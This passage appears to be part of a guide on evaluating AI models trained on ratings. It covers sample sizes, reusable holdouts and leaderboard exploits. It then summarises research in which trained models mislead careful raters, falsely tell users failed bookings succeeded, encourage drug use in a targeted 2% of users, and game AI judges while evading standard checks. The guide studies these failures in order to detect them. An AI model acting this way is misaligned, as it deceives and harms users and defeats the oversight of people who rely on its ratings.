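| 70% to 67% | 3,760 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,000 |

With only 200 cases per version, the team would miss a fall from 70% to 65% about four times out of five. If auditors catch only half of the errors, the measured fall is only from 85% to 82.5%, and the team needs about 3,400 cases per version.

The team needs fewer questions if it gives both versions the same ones. Suppose the old version alone is right on 10% of questions and the new version alone on 5%. Only these questions affect the comparison, and the team needs about 460 questions in total, including those on which the versions agree. At fifty minutes per answer, about what OpenAI's contractors spent on reviewing code, an expert audit of both versions' answers would take 770 hours instead of 2,280.

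A result that is not statistically significant does not show that quality has held up. If the old version scores 70% and the new one 69%, with 1,370 separate cases each, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 2.4. The team should decide beforehand how large a fall it can tolerate, and launch only if the interval excludes any larger fall. With a limit of 3 points, the team would need more data before launching this version.

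### What reuse costs

The calculation assumes that the team looks at the cases once. Suppose instead that it tests 20 versions on the same 1,000 questions and picks the best. If all 20 are really 70% correct, each score has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will look, on average, about 2.7 points better than it is.

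| Versions tested | Exaggeration with 1,000 cases | Exaggeration with 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |

This exaggeration is large enough to hide real harm. If training had lowered the true score of all 20 versions to 68%, the highest-scoring one would still score about 70.8% on average and appear to beat the old version's 70%. The exaggeration is smaller when versions tend to fail on the same questions, dropping from 2.7 to 1.9 points if their chance errors have a correlation of 0.5.

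Testing the winner on fresh questions removes this kind of error, because its luck doesn't carry over. But selection also favours versions that suit the quirks of the measure, such as a grader's tendency to score a certain format higher, and fresh questions don't remove that advantage. Suppose versions vary as much in how well they suit the grader as in real quality, and the two are unrelated. By a formula that Gao and colleagues give for such cases, only half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, however many questions the team uses. The team needs a different kind of measure to detect this.

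Reusing held-out data does more damage when each result guides the next attempt. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases in which everything was random, so the true accuracy of any classifier was 50%. Following a common procedure, they kept the variables that correlated with the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier and tested it on the same held-out cases. It appeared to be more than 63% accurate.

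Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a contestant could deliberately exploit this in a machine learning competition with a public leaderboard. The contestant submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score above 50% and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 yes/no questions and 400 submissions, the vote should score about 57% without any knowledge of the subject. A development team that keeps adjusting its model to the latest audit score does something similar by accident.

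### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a method that limits how much each test reveals. The team splits its graded questions into an open set, which developers can study freely, and a locked set, which only a program can read. For each new version, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns only the open score. If they differ by more than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the locked score with a little random noise and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. The program also adds noise to the threshold.

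For example, if a version scores 72% on the open set and 70% on the locked set, the developers see 72% and learn only that the locked score is close to it. If the scores are 76% and 70%, they see a figure near 70%, and the budget shrinks. In the experiment with random data, this procedure prevented the false 63% result and gave an estimate within about 4 points of the truth.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer will be close to the true value until the budget runs out. The number of tests can grow exponentially with the size of the locked set, but the number that reveal a discrepancy can grow only about quadratically, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out. The proof requires far too much data to be practical. Under Dwork and colleagues' formula, 20 tests with a budget of two, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence would require about nine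 million locked cases. They say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser ones. A team that also uses looser settings is taking a sensible precaution, but without the formal guarantee.

They also describe a simpler version that suits launch decisions better. The program answers only yes or no to a question such as "Is the locked score below 67%?", and it stops after a set number of alarms. With 20 questions and at most two alarms, only 191 histories of answers are possible before the last question. The chance that the locked score is misleading for the last version is therefore at most 191 times the chance for a version chosen in advance. With 2,000 locked cases, the chance of an error of more than 5 points is below 0.01% for one version chosen in advance, so it is below 2% for the last version. If the program released exact scores,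 there would be far too many possible histories for this argument to work.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, and otherwise it repeats the old one. Suppose the best score is 70% and the margin is 2 points. Submissions that score 71.1% and 68.4% both get the reply "70%". A submission that scores 72.6% gets "72%", because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. In a variant that needs no preset margin, a submission must beat the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between their scores on the same questions.

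The Ladder guarantees that the best published score stays close to the true quality of the best version so far, even after a very large number of submissions. Its worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, as the majority-vote trick shows.

The guarantee does not cover the other versions, so the Ladder is poor at detecting declines. A version that falls from 70% to 60% gets the same reply as one that stays at 70%. The Ladder is useful for choosing between checkpoints, but a yes/no test is better for blocking a harmful launch. The protection also weakens if several groups keep separate Ladders on the same cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of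 accounts one participant controls. Five product teams that share their results would count as five accounts.

Ordinary reuse of held-out data does not always cause trouble. Blum and Hardt reran a competition from the contest site Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Reuse had done little harm to the original leaderboard, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking. They suggest that people who only check whether a new attempt clearly beats their best are already doing roughly what the Ladder does.

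These methods protect only against chance patterns in the cases, so they cannot fix a measure that already serves as a reward. Fresh cases are still the simplest protection against those patterns. If 460 new questions are enough to compare two versions, a team that launches once a month needs about 5,500 a year, and it can move each used set to the open pool.

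## What happens to the checks when a model is trained on the ratings

An AI model trained on ratings changes with every round of training, unlike a survey question, which stays the same however people answer it. A check that worked on the starting model may therefore mean less a few months later.

### Two questions to ask of each check

The team should ask whether the rated model's output can change the result of a check, and whether the check detects a rater who reads carefully but judges wrongly.

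| Check | Can the rated model's output change the result? | Does it register an attentive rater who is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Hardly, apart from tiring some raters | No |
| Planted errors | Somewhat, if the team plants them in the model's own answers | Yes, but only for the planted errors |
| Repeat items | Yes, in either direction | No |
| Circular triads | Yes, in either direction | No |
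| Inter-rater agreement | Yes, in either direction | Only if most other raters are right |
| Held-out measure | Only by changing the outcome, if the measure is independent | Yes, as a gap between ratings and outcome |

Instructed-response items and trap questions still catch careless people after a model is trained on the ratings, because the team writes these checks itself. They don't catch AI respondents, or raters who read carefully but are persuaded by a wrong answer. Training on the ratings makes persuasive wrong answers more common if raters reward them.

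Planted errors show that attentive raters can be wrong. The team can also use them to test whether a new model version's style makes mistakes harder to notice. They plant the same error in an answer from the old version and one from the new version, then compare how often raters catch it.

The rates of disagreement on repeat items and of circular triads depend on how different the answers seem to the rater. Suppose training produces some answers that sound confident and others that hedge, and raters prefer the confident ones. If their chance of reversing a choice falls from 20% to 10%, the simple error model from earlier predicts that disagreement on repeats will fall from 32% to 18% and circular triads from 16% to 9%. Both rates would improve just as much if the raters preferred accurate answers instead. If all the answers start to sound equally convincing, both rates will get worse even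 though the raters are as careful as before.

A held-out measure changes when the outcome changes, which is its purpose. It stops being independent if the auditors can be misled by the same answers as the raters, for example because they have equally little time and no access to sources.

If the team adds a check to the reward, the model may learn to pass it without losing the fault it was meant to detect. Capable models may also recognise test items and respond to them differently from ordinary requests.

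### Careful raters who approved wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They trained another to write programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

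For the questions, the experiment used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was whether a solution passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63).

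The raters had a financial reason to try hard. Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each question and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. Their pay ranged from $1 for a fully confident mistake to $9 for a fully confident correct verdict. Wen and colleagues had initially hired 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, then used a trial round of ten items to drop those who agreed blindly with the model, worked carelessly or submitted work that appeared to come from ChatGPT.

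| | Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward from general votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. In the first, raters ended up making more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

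The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three set-ups, so a few gullible raters do not explain these results. A loss of effort does not explain them either, and a speed check would not have detected the problem. Raters used the full three minutes per question both before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

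Raters' confidence did not reveal their mistakes either. On questions, they more often said they were 100% sure of a wrong argument after the model was trained. On programs, the increase was mainly in verdicts at 75% confidence. The pay scheme discouraged raters from choosing 50%, so these levels are not true probabilities.

The answers suggest how this happened. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence sounded relevant. The original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained version kept to one side. Programs written after training used fewer helper functions and had more complicated logic, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the new program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier one, but it passed every test the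 rater wrote. The earlier program's clear structure made its error easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses the model's internal activations instead of human judgment. It identified flawed code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the model trained on approval.

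### Agreement can rise as accuracy falls

The share of wrong answers that raters approve also determines how often they agree. If two raters judge a wrong answer independently and each approves it with probability f, then:

P(agree) = f² + (1 − f)²

The table applies this formula to the experiment's results. It is an illustration, not a measurement of how often the raters agreed.

| Set-up | Wrong answers approved | Calculated agreement on wrong answers |
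|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 50% → 58% |
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 52% → 55% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 58% → 50% |

In both question set-ups, agreement rises while accuracy falls. On programs, agreement and accuracy both fall. Agreement is lowest when raters split evenly, and it rises as more of them give the same rating, whether that rating is right or wrong. If training continued until raters approved 90% of wrong answers, two raters would agree on 82% of them. Real agreement would be somewhat higher throughout, because some wrong answers fool almost all raters and others fool almost none.

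Even after correcting for chance, agreement between raters can rise as they make more mistakes. Suppose raters compare each wrong answer with a right one, shown in random order, and pick the wrong one 46.7% of the time before the model is trained and 70.2% after. Kappa then rises from 0.00 to 0.16.

Adding raters makes the majority verdict less accurate once most raters are wrong. With the general-votes figures, a majority of eleven independent raters would approve 41% of wrong answers before training and 92% after. A team that trained the model on the later verdicts would teach it that nearly all of its wrong answers were good.

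### A flaw in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that some of the effect may come from how the models were trained. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so training could mainly improve how convincing the answers sounded.

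Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general-votes reward, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and full passages for both the model and the reward model. The reward then rose together with the share of correct answers, which went from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, correctness stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the other reward model. For the programming task, they found that the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not run a corrected version. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters cannot check long documents either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the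 original paper does not mention this.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about raters much less. Whatever made the new answers more convincing, screened and well-paid raters approved more of the wrong ones, and nothing about their effort showed that this was happening.

A reward model that scores answers about a document without seeing the document can learn only what good answers sound like. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose much less.

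### Users whom the model can recognise

Ordinary users reveal things about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their reactions can learn to treat some of them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, played by other AI models. The Llama model had already been through safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start.

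In one setting, a simulated user asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users reward it, the model still learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% sensible advice. It told the two groups apart using clues in their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not say that the 2% were gullible.

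Standard evaluations missed most of this. Scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity often barely changed, and they did not change at all when only 2% of users rewarded harm. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Reading the model's written reasoning would not have been a dependable check either, because the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

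Williams and colleagues also had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This reduced harm in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge let through.

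### Why an average hides 2% of users

Suppose a model gives good advice in 70% of conversations, and training lowers this to 20% for 2% of users but leaves it the same for everyone else. The overall share falls by 0.02 × 50, or one percentage point, to 69%. The team would need 33,000 conversations per version to detect this drop reliably, according to the sample-size formula for held-out measures.

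If the team could look at those users separately, about a dozen conversations per version would be enough, and a random sample of 600 users would contain about that many. The team would see no warning in the average rating, because if approval among these users rose from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by 0.8 points.

It is hard to know whom to look at. One method is to send the model pairs of messages that differ only in what the user discloses. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* with 15 models acting as companies' customer assistants. For example, the customer said that money was extremely tight in one message and that it was not an issue in the other. Some of the assistants had a hidden instruction to promote an option they would not otherwise have recommended.

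With an open instruction of this kind, the nine open models used a customer's financial strain as a sales argument more often than they used the matched statement. The difference was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 points for emotional distress, after adjusting for the models' behaviour without the instruction. The models showed no such effect with customers who said they had nobody to talk to, so a team that tested only loneliness would have missed the other two effects.

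AI judges cannot yet dependably replace such paired tests. Jiang and colleagues found that judges without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy in recognising replies that exploited a disclosure. Detectors trained on labelled examples reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

### Do stronger models do this too?

The experiments above have limits. Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are very weak by 2026 standards, and gave raters little time. Williams and colleagues simulated their users, although they found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They argue that the same result would occur if only a small minority of real users rewarded harm. That seems plausible, but a simulation cannot show how large that minority is or how easily a model could recognise it.

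Milder versions of the problem have appeared in real products. Users gave Meta's chatbot more heart reactions as its helpfulness score fell, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was sycophantic.

The largest experiment with people is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three studies, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models, some of them far larger than those in the earlier experiments. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, then used it at every turn to choose the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This differs from training on ratings, but it also selects for an effect on people without checking the facts.

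| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, replies chosen by the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Open models, trained on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

Choosing replies this way had a smaller effect on commercial models, including GPT-4.5, raising their persuasiveness by 0.63 points on average. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

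The effect can be stronger when an AI judge replaces human raters. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) describes a test in which researchers optimised a strategy for writing scientific hypotheses for a judge's score. The score rose from 6.63 to 8.75, while the share of hypotheses that were true fell from 40% to 3%, no better than chance on that dataset. The dataset is private, and the researchers say they do not rely on this test.

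Ratings and quality can also improve together, as they did when Chandna and colleagues restored the missing passages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that among open models with the same conversational training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate.

*PrivacyAlign* trained a reward model on people's judgements of emails and messages written by AI agents, including which reply they preferred and which replies leaked private information. When the researchers used it to train a small Nemotron model, the share of replies with leaks fell from 56% to 28%, but the share that left out something the recipient needed rose from 53% to 62%. They had excluded the labels for omissions from the reward model's training because there were too few of them. The share of replies with neither fault rose from 19% to 26%.

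The results so far suggest that much depends on whether answering correctly is the easiest way to get a good rating. A stronger model can do this more often, but its remaining errors may be harder for raters to see, and the experiments with people have not yet covered the strongest models of 2026. Strong models also differ from one another. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, three Gemini models promoted the hidden goal in 86% to 91% of replies when openly instructed to, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2% under any version of the instruction. Those tests measured obedience to instructions, not the effect of training on ratings, but they show that a developer's choices can make a very large difference to how a model behaves.

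### More time and fresh raters

More time would almost certainly have helped with the questions. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words, which take nine minutes to read at 400 words per minute, and the raters had only three minutes. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Extra time helps less with difficult code, since OpenAI's code reviewers were not rushed and still missed many planted bugs.

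The team cannot slow down every rating, but it can ask some raters to take their time over a random sample. Suppose ordinary raters approve 60% of the old version's answers and 70% of the new version's, while the slower raters approve 50% of both. The ten-point gain then probably comes from answers that look better only on a quick reading. Slower ratings of about 380 answers from each version would be enough to detect a real ten-point gain.

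Fresh raters, whose judgements played no part in training, protect against a reward model that has learned the habits of particular people, but not against weaknesses that most people share. In the general-votes set-up, the reward model was trained on votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, yet the model trained with it also misled raters hired on the freelance site Upwork.

Fresh raters are more useful against targeting. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. An outsider who read the therapy conversations would probably object to the encouragement of drug use, even though the user had liked it. To catch the false bookings, the outsider would also need to see the booking tool's output, so giving raters better information is often more useful than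 replacing them.

### AI help after a first judgement

An AI assistant can point out things that a rater has missed, but a rater who sees its analysis first may simply adopt it. *PrivacyAlign* used a two-step rating to reduce this risk:

1. The rater reads the situation and two replies, marks whether each reply leaks private information or omits something necessary, chooses the better one and explains the choice.
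2. After the rater has submitted all of this, an AI-written comparison appears. It lists the information in each reply and notes which items appear in only one of them, without judging either reply.
3. The rater may then revise the labels, the choice and the explanation.

A team that copies this method should keep both verdicts, because the AI comparison can only have influenced the second. It should also test the revisions on items with known answers, because agreement between raters doesn't show whether the comparison helped. Suppose 600 of 1,000 raters are right at first. After reading the comparison, 150 of the other 400 correct their mistake, but 50 who were right change to the wrong answer. Now 700 are right, and the chance that two raters agree has risen from 52% to 58%. If a misleading comparison had instead reduced the number who were right to 300, agreement would also have risen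 to 58%.

Comparing the two replies cannot reveal a fact that both leave out, even with a list of their contents. Raters in *PrivacyAlign* did not see the emails, records and other material that the AI agent had consulted, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other reply included the missing fact. An assistant closely related to the rated model may also miss the same errors that the model misses.

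A stricter version would have raters work out their own answer before they see the model's. Researchers have tried this with AI judges. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a judge that could see the model's answer accepted 72% of wrong answers, even when told to reason step by step. Making the judge answer first keeps the model's answer from influencing it, but, as the title states, the judge's own errors remain. People would probably have the same problem with questions they cannot answer themselves.

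### Rating after the outcome

Some errors become obvious as soon as the user acts on the advice. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people used a shopping chatbot to find a product with a particular feature. Half used a model trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and half used one trained on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. An AI model gave the training ratings, but the ratings in the table come from the 200 people.

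| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A team that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the two models. The delayed rating showed which model was worse because it reflected whether the product actually had the feature, regardless of what the chatbot had claimed.

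*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured those claims in the same kind of shop. When the chatbot had no information about whether the cheapest product had the requested feature, training on immediate satisfaction raised how often it claimed that the product did from 21% to 85%. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 12% to 68%. Estimates of what the model internally treated as true changed much less, so the training seems to have affected how truthfully it reported the facts more than how accurately it represented them.

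Both papers used small models. Buying a product with one required feature is also an unusually simple case. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove right or wrong, and many other things will affect the result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for decisions with several stages.
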